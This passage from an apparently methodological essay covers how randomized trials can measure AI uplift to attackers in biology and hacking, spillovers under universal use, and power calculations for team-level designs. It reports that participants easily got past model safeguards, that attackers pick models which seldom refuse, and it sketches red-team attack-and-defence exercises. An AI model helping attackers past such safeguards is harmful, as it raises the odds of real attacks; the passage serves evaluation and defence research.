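Developers can lower p or a by training models to refuse dangerous requests, or by blocking them with separate filters called classifiers. Hong and colleagues' participants used models without safety classifiers, so the trial estimates how much the models could help people who don't face those filters. Safeguards may not be much of a barrier, since 89.6 percent of participants in the computer-based biology study reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite them.

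How much a safeguard reduces total harm also depends on what else attackers can use. Suppose three equally good models each raise p from 2 to 3 percent. If one developer makes its model perfectly safe, attackers who can switch to either of the others still have a 3 percent chance. If all three developers do so, p returns to 2 percent. Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it rarely interrupted authorized testing with safety refusals, and attackers can choose a model for the same reason. A trial comparing one model with internet search can't show the effect of switching, because it would find the same uplift of one percentage point whether or not the other two models existed.

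### When a few people cause most of the harm

The p in the formula is the average chance among people who attack, who may differ greatly from trial participants. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers cannot recruit real attackers and must use students or professionals with different motives. It adds that policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behaviour rather than average effects.

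Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 10 to 30 percent for the one person in 100 who has some relevant skill, and leaves everyone else's chance at 0.1 percent. In a trial with a random sample, the expected average gain is 0.2 percentage points. If half of attackers have that skill, the average gain among attackers is 10 points, fifty times as large. A random group of 77 people, the number who had AI in Hong and colleagues' trial, would have a 46 percent chance of including nobody with the skill, and the trial would then miss the effect altogether.

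The hacking trial shows how unevenly behaviour can be distributed. Participants with AI took 505 actions against systems they had no permission to attack, compared with 8 in the other group. Four of the 20 people with AI took 87 percent of their group's actions, so the average was 25 per person but the median was 5.5. These actions were not crimes, but real damage could be just as concentrated among a few people.

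Persistence matters too. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that the group with AI should have about as many people as one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. For an attacker with a 1 percent chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people. Such an attacker can turn poor odds into good ones. With a 1 percent chance of success on each try, and the same odds every time, the attacker eventually succeeds about half the time if nobody intervenes:

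0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.50

If AI doubles the attacker's chance of success on each try from 1 to 2 percent, the attacker's overall chance rises by only a third, from about 50 to 67 percent. A trial limited to one try would show the doubling but not the smaller overall increase.

### Trials as an early warning

Researchers can measure a rise in p before anyone has used a model to cause harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, argues that publishing results gives others time to introduce safeguards, speed up defensive technology and prepare society in other ways. It argues that this is especially important for models anyone can download, because developers often cannot undo the release.

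A trial's result can also indicate how much better defences need to become. If AI multiplies p by R and attempts stay the same, defenders can keep the number of successes constant by raising s to

1 − (1 − s) / R

In the hacking trial, people with AI were 4.3 times as likely to reach the internal network. Defenders who had been stopping half of such attackers would need to stop 88 percent to keep successful attacks from rising, and more if attempts also increased. Partial progress can be an even earlier sign of risk. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants with AI got further through the procedures but did not finish more often, and people who reach the later steps may be more likely to finish eventually.

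A null result is much weaker evidence of safety. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied. Another described a "boiling frog" problem, in which the baseline for comparison shifts as the technology advances. If each of five successive models raises p by 10 percent over the one before, every trial might be too small to detect the change, but together the five models would raise p by 61 percent.

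Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, noting that more capable biology tools had appeared in the meantime. Romero-Severson and colleagues think repeating such experiments for every new model is impractical. They propose running a few large ones to find out exactly where AI helps people, then building automated tests of those points that developers can run on each new release.

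## How could an AI evaluation measure effects at universal use?

An evaluator can measure the effects of widespread AI use by giving a system to everyone in some teams or markets, to half the people in others, and to nobody in the rest. For the same precision, such a trial needs far more participants than one that assigns access person by person. It also usually requires help from whoever controls access to the system. Without such a trial, an evaluator can still report how much the estimated effect might change at universal use.

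### What current guidance recommends

Current guidance on AI trials treats spillovers mainly as a problem to limit. Paskov and colleagues say that trials in other fields also face such interference, but that the standard remedies are inadequate when the treatment is a language model. Their interviewees suggested recruiting people who live far apart, scheduling the treatment and control groups at different times, lending the control group restricted laptops, and monitoring AI use. They also proposed an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants could admit to breaking the rules without penalty and researchers could exclude their data.

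*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to choose the unit of randomization according to who affects whom, and to randomize whole groups where necessary. For example, an employee might share AI-generated templates with colleagues in the control group.

This advice protects the estimate of the direct effect, but it is not enough to forecast the effects of a general release. Separating participants removes spillovers from the data, but people in ordinary workplaces will keep sharing templates.

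The two aims are easy to confuse. The same paper's glossary defines the average treatment effect as the difference between assigning everyone in a population to treatment and assigning everyone to control, and describes it as the usual target of trials with full compliance. That difference is the global treatment effect, but when people affect each other, an individual-level trial with full compliance estimates the direct effect instead.

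### From the decision to the design

Suppose an insurance company has 60 teams of 20 claims handlers and is considering an AI assistant for all of them. Its evaluators should start with the saturation that the decision concerns. The company has to choose between no access and access for everyone, so it needs the global treatment effect. A government considering the release of a new model may face a different choice, because many people already use similar ones. In the linear saturation model, b is what the first user gains, c is the change for people without AI as saturation goes from 0 to 100 percent, and d is the change in the value of a person's own access. When saturation rises from s₀ to s₁, the average outcome changes by

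(b + c)(s₁ − s₀) + d(s₁² − s₀²)

For the complementary tools described earlier (b = 4, c = 0, d = 6), increasing use from 40 to 80 percent raises the average outcome by about 4.5, less than half of the global effect of 10.

Far fewer people may use a system than have access to it. In the hospital experiment behind *Directional AI Advice*, only 17 percent of patients with access to the chatbot used it. Only half of the online bookings with the exposed doctors came with access, and about a third of the hospital's outpatients walked in without booking, so roughly 6 percent of those doctors' patients arrived with the chatbot's advice. To learn what happens in a clinic where most patients arrive with such advice, researchers would have to encourage people to use the chatbot as well as offer it.

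Next, the evaluators need to find out who affects whom. They could ask handlers who helps them, and check which supervisors and specialists their claims pass through. If these people mostly belong to the same team, teams can serve as clusters. But if every team sends difficult claims to one legal department, a longer queue there will delay all 60 teams equally. The evaluators would then have to measure the queue and model its effect separately.

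They can then choose the saturations. Borusyak and colleagues consider a simplified case in which a person's outcome depends on the share of other group members who are treated, and not on her own treatment. Their best design can be implemented with a mix of groups at 0, 50 and 100 percent. For groups of 20, their formula puts about 95 percent of groups at either 0 or 100 percent, even when it allows for the strongest correlations between people. Claims handlers' own access also affects their outcomes, so the company needs more teams at 50 percent to separate that effect from the effect of their teammates' access.

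During the trial, the evaluators should measure the work of handlers who don't have the assistant as carefully as the work of those who use it. They should also record anything that might carry an effect from one person to another, such as waiting times for a supervisor, how many claims come back with errors, and how often handlers help each other. In a market, they would also record prices. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* mentions a less obvious channel, in which AI may change the search results some customers see by changing what other customers buy.

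Finally, the evaluators should decide on the analysis before they see any results. A saturation design allows many comparisons, and one of them may look impressive by chance. They should register which comparison is the main one, how long they will follow the teams, and how much harm to non-users would count against a rollout. Liu and colleagues' test of whether anyone's spillover exceeds a limit also requires choosing that limit in advance.

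### A worked design with 60 teams

Suppose the company randomly assigns 20 teams to each of three saturations (0, 50 and 100 percent), and the intracluster correlation is 0.1. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. At a 5 percent significance threshold, that requires an effect of at least about 2.8 standard errors.

There are 400 people at 0 percent and 400 at 100 percent. The design effect for teams of 20 is 2.9, so in standard deviations of individual performance

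SE = √[2.9 × (1/400 + 1/400)] = 0.12

and the smallest detectable global treatment effect is 2.8 × 0.12, or about 0.34. An individual-level trial that divided 1,200 unrelated people equally would have

SE = √(1/600 + 1/600) = 0.058

and could detect an effect of 0.16. The same method gives the other figures in this table.

| Quantity | Comparison | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Global treatment effect | Everyone, 100% and 0% teams | 0.34 |
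| Direct effect at 50% saturation | With and without AI, 50% teams | 0.27 |
| Spillover on people without AI | Without AI, 50% and 0% teams | 0.36 |
| Partial-equilibrium bias | Direct effect at 50% minus global effect | 0.43 |
| Effect in an individual-level trial of 1,200 | With and without AI | 0.16 |

The bias is the hardest quantity to measure, because its estimate contains the errors of both the direct and the global effect. Suppose handlers with the assistant outperform teammates without it by 0.30, but teams where everyone has it outperform teams where no one does by only 0.10. The estimated bias is 0.20, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.50. Although two-thirds of the apparent benefit disappears at universal use, the interval includes zero, so chance could explain the difference. The trial would be much more likely to detect the bias if a direct effect of 0.5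 disappeared completely.

An equal split between the three saturations is close to the best choice for measuring the bias. If the company wanted to measure only the global effect, it could put 30 teams at each extreme and detect an effect as small as 0.28, but it could not estimate the direct effect. To match the individual-level trial's 0.16, it would need 87 teams at each extreme, or 3,480 people in total. Leaks between teams could force the evaluators to pair up neighbouring teams and treat each pair as one cluster, which would raise the smallest detectable global effect from 0.34 to 0.44, assuming the same intracluster correlation.

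Adjusting for handlers' performance before the trial can recover some precision. If that performance explains half of the variation both within and between teams, the smallest detectable effect falls from 0.34 to 0.24. A stricter significance threshold raises it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, and planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 where earlier studies give no better guide. At that threshold and without the adjustment, the smallest global effect the 60-team design could detect is about 0.44, and detecting 0.3 would take about 43 teams at each extreme.

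Actual trials with teams face the same limits. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) describes an experiment on creative work with 450 students in 150 teams of three. The researchers planned for 30 teams in each of five conditions, enough to detect a difference between two conditions of about 0.74 standard deviations of team results. On the same scale, the smallest detectable global effect in the claims handlers' trial is about 0.89. Despite random assignment, teams with AI throughout the process scored lower on emotional stability than teams in the control group. Adjusting for this and other characteristics did not reduce the estimated effect, but the researchers could check this only because they had measured those characteristics.

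### Staggered rollouts for workplace tools

A company that plans to give everyone a tool can often run a saturation trial at little extra cost. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that companies often introduce products in phases anyway, and that working with academics could turn these phases into experiments. Paskov and colleagues list this idea as a remedy for problems of recruitment and interpretation, not interference. But if the company introduces the tool to whole teams in a random order, it can also measure spillovers within teams. The insurance company could give the assistant to everyone in 20 teams, half the people in another 20 and no one in the last 20, then extend it to all 60 teams after six months.

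*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a four-week trial of an assistant for customer-service agents on Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The trial covered about 2.56 million chats and 5,940 new agents, who made up 15.6 percent of the site's official agents. It ended on 19 February 2024, and all agents received the assistant the next day, which left no control group for studying the effects of general use. Comparing the whole service before and after the launch would be unreliable because the trial period included the Chinese New Year holiday. If the agents shared a queue of customers, faster work by some would have shortened the wait for everyone, and only a comparison between separate queues could have shown by how much.

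When India introduced biometric payment cards for welfare recipients, randomly chosen subdistricts received them first, a "buffer" group second and the control group last. *A Design-Based Approach to Testing and Inference in (Quasi-)Experiments with Spillovers* (2026) notes that researchers did not survey households in the buffer areas, so they counted these areas as untreated when estimating how much treatment surrounded each household. Counting them as 10 to 50 percent treated gave similar results and usually larger total effects. In an AI rollout, the company can avoid such assumptions by collecting data from every wave and logging when each team starts to use the tool.

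Evaluators should compare teams on the same dates, since demand and the tool itself may change between waves. They should also look for anticipation, such as handlers postponing difficult claims until they get the assistant. The comparison ends when the last teams get access. Even a well-run rollout within one company cannot show how competitors would respond. To measure that, researchers would need to vary access between whole markets.

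### Whole markets for hiring

An online labour platform could randomize access to an application tool by type of work, such as translation, accounting or web design. Every applicant would get the tool in some types of work, half would in others, and nobody would in the rest. Freelancer.com's launch of its AI Bid Writer lacked this comparison. The platform could count total hires and callbacks, track outcomes for applicants without the tool, and record how long employers spend choosing. It could also pay a random sample of the people hired to take a skills test, to find out whether employers hire less able people.

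The markets should share few employers and applicants. An employer who stops trusting polished letters for translation jobs may also distrust them for accounting jobs, which would cause some of the same loss in markets without the tool. Su and Yan correct for such spillover by counting how many treated and untreated contacts each person has and estimating an effect per contact. This works if influence grows in proportion to the number of contacts. Distrust might spread differently, since one bad hire could change how an employer reads every later application.

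The trial must also last long enough for employers to notice the change. On Freelancer.com, tailored letters began to lose their value within a month of the tool's launch, but employers might take much longer to adopt alternatives such as paid trial tasks.

### Rival messages in separate communities

To study competing persuasion, researchers could randomly assign communities to four groups, in which residents can talk to a chatbot arguing for one side of an issue, a chatbot arguing for the other side, both chatbots, or neither. If neither chatbot changes the other's effect, opinion in communities with both should move by the sum of the two separate effects. The researchers should also survey residents who never used a chatbot, to find out whether users pass on what they heard. They should measure the spread of opinions as well as the average.

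Testing whether the effects are additive takes a large sample. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends about four times as many participants for testing an interaction as for testing a main effect. Even a single chatbot may be hard to study if people seldom encounter its argument. Suppose researchers survey 200 people per community, and differences between communities account for 2 percent of the variation in opinion. Detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, the estimate from the trial of eight weeks of covert persuasion, would take about 340 communities in each of two groups, or 136,000 people in total. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 40 communities in each group.

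Such an experiment could influence real decisions, so researchers should choose an issue on which no vote is due, get participants' consent, and tell them afterwards what the chatbots were instructed to do. Residents who never used a chatbot may still hear its arguments from neighbours without having consented, which is a reason to keep the stakes low. Communities must also be separate enough that residents of one don't discuss the issue with residents of another, so towns far apart would suit the experiment better than groups on the same social network.

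### Attack and defence exercises for misuse

Evaluators can simulate universal use of a dangerous capability, since it would be unethical to give it to every potential attacker in some towns. In cybersecurity, for example, ten professional testers could attack an isolated copy of a company's network while five defenders protect it. The researchers would randomly give AI to none, half or all of the attackers, and separately to none or all of the defenders, which makes six combinations.

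Attackers who face the same defenders affect each other. If one triggers an alarm, the defenders may block the rest, or be too busy to notice them. Each exercise is therefore one cluster, however many people take part. With 36 exercises, no attackers would have AI in 12, and all attackers would have it in another 12. Between these two groups, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation in exercise-level results. They would need 360 attackers and 180 defenders, unless the same people took part in several exercises, in which case they might learn from one to the next.

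Such exercises can provide evidence on two of the four terms in the risk formula: the chance that an attempt would succeed if nobody intervened, and the share of those successes that defenders stop. Researchers could also vary the number of attackers to find the point at which defenders no longer cope, and repeat an exercise over several days to see how quickly defenders adapt. But the researchers decide how many people attack, so they would need other evidence, such as criminal activity and the prices of attack tools, to estimate how many people would try in reality. Realism is another difficulty. One expert running a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that if the simulated environment isn't realistic, nobody will care about the uplift it shows.

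In biology, health officials could practise detecting and containing an invented outbreak. This would reveal slow decisions and gaps in communication, but give only a rough idea of how many real attacks they could stop. The organizers would have to assume how fast the disease spreads and how soon a vaccine arrives.

### When few people still work without AI

All these designs need people who go without AI, and such people are becoming harder to find. METR's second trial of coding tools ran into this problem even though it restricted AI for only some tasks. Some developers declined to take part, others held back tasks, and some were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI. One finished none of those tasks. Another admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people,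 though it thinks the main cause was that developers had come to expect more from AI.

The measurements themselves became less reliable. Developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also said that the quality of their work, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI, and a comparison of time alone would miss these differences.

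METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, and fixed tasks that developers cannot choose. It also considered having each developer use AI for everything or for nothing. Under that design, developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise. A saturation trial is even more demanding, because whole teams must work without AI, perhaps for months.

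Secret use reduces the difference in AI use between teams. Suppose a fifth of the people in the 0 percent teams use AI anyway, and a tenth of those in the 100 percent teams don't use it, so the real difference is 70 percentage points. If the effect is proportional to use, the trial measures only 70 percent of the global treatment effect, and the smallest global effect that the 60-team design can detect rises from 0.34 to 0.48.

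Researchers can run trials in places where AI is still uncommon. The hospital in the chatbot experiment served mostly rural patients with little experience of digital technology, which kept other AI use low. Results from such places may not apply where people already know how to use AI well. Elsewhere, researchers can compare a new system with the ones people already have. Workers may be much more willing to go a few months without the newest model than without any AI. This comparison would measure the effect of releasing the new model, but not the total effect of AI.

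### Changing models and company control

An AI system may also change during a trial. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. In a staggered rollout, early and late teams might therefore start with different systems. Developers could keep a fixed version available to researchers for the length of a study. If they don't, researchers should record which version each team used and describe the result as the average effect of a changing system.

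The AI model tested in a long trial may be out of date before the trial ends. Evaluators could repeat a small individual-level trial with each new model and use one large saturation trial to estimate the ratio of the global effect to the direct effect. Suppose the large trial found a direct effect of 0.30 and a global effect of 0.18, a ratio of 60 percent. If a later model has a direct effect of 0.50, the same ratio gives a global effect of 0.30. This estimate is rough at best because the ratio can change. It will fall as models improve if the extra work runs into a bottleneck, and it may rise if people learn to reorganize their work around AI.

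Outside researchers usually cannot withhold a public chatbot from a town or turn it on for a whole industry, so they need the cooperation of the company that runs it. Companies may have little interest in measuring losses to people who aren't their customers, and may not want to publish what they find. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. One expert said a contract can guarantee researchers the right to publish, but whether they can get such terms depends on their bargaining power. Governments could strengthen researchers' position by asking for a randomized rollout as a condition of buying a system for public services.

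### What to report without spillover data

Most evaluators will still have only an individual-level trial. They should report what share of the relevant market used the system during the trial, not just what share of the sample had access. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating results that covers the population, the type of access, the effect, the comparison and the study period. Evaluators could add a separate entry for saturation, which the template lacks. They should also name the people most likely to gain or lose from other people's use, and say whether the trial measured effects on them.

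A report can then give a range for the global treatment effect. In the linear model, if S is the saturation during the trial,

Global treatment effect = trial's estimate + c + d(1 − S)

Suppose a trial finds that an AI assistant raises freelancers' earnings by 10 percent of their previous earnings, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 14, when a tenth of freelancers in the market have it. The evaluators think c lies between −8 and 3, and d between −2 and 2.

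| Assumption | c | d | Global treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spillovers | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Non-users lose half the trial's gain | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Least favourable values | −8 | −2 | 0.2 |
| Most favourable values | 3 | 2 | 14.8 |

The range from 0.2 to 14.8 reflects only uncertainty about spillovers. If the evaluators also allow for chance by using the two ends of the confidence interval, the range widens to about −4 to 19. This wider range depends on limits that the evaluators chose, so it is not a new confidence interval. They should set those limits before they see the result and explain where the limits come from. A market where a similar tool has already spread would be a good source. In Munro and colleagues' simulated freelancing market, less than a quarter of the trial's estimate remained at universal use, which supports a pessimistic lower limit where freelancers compete for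 much the same customers.

Evaluators should also report how large the spillover would have to be to change the decision. If d is zero, universal use stops raising average earnings when c reaches −10, meaning freelancers without the assistant would eventually lose as much as users gained in the trial. Readers who know the market can judge whether such a loss is likely. The linear range can miss effects that begin suddenly, so evaluators should describe any known limit, such as the number of applications clients can read, and calculate when widespread use would reach it.

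For tests of dangerous capabilities, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would have led to a higher risk rating, and whether they registered these conditions beforehand. They also ask for a prediction of how the model's performance will improve over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if anyone can download it. Their main standard covers benchmark tests, but the same requirements would be useful for uplift trials. Developers could also forecast how many people will use the model and for what. If they expected a fifth of freelancers to adopt an assistant and half had done so within three months, they would know to recalculate the range and look for losses among the other half.
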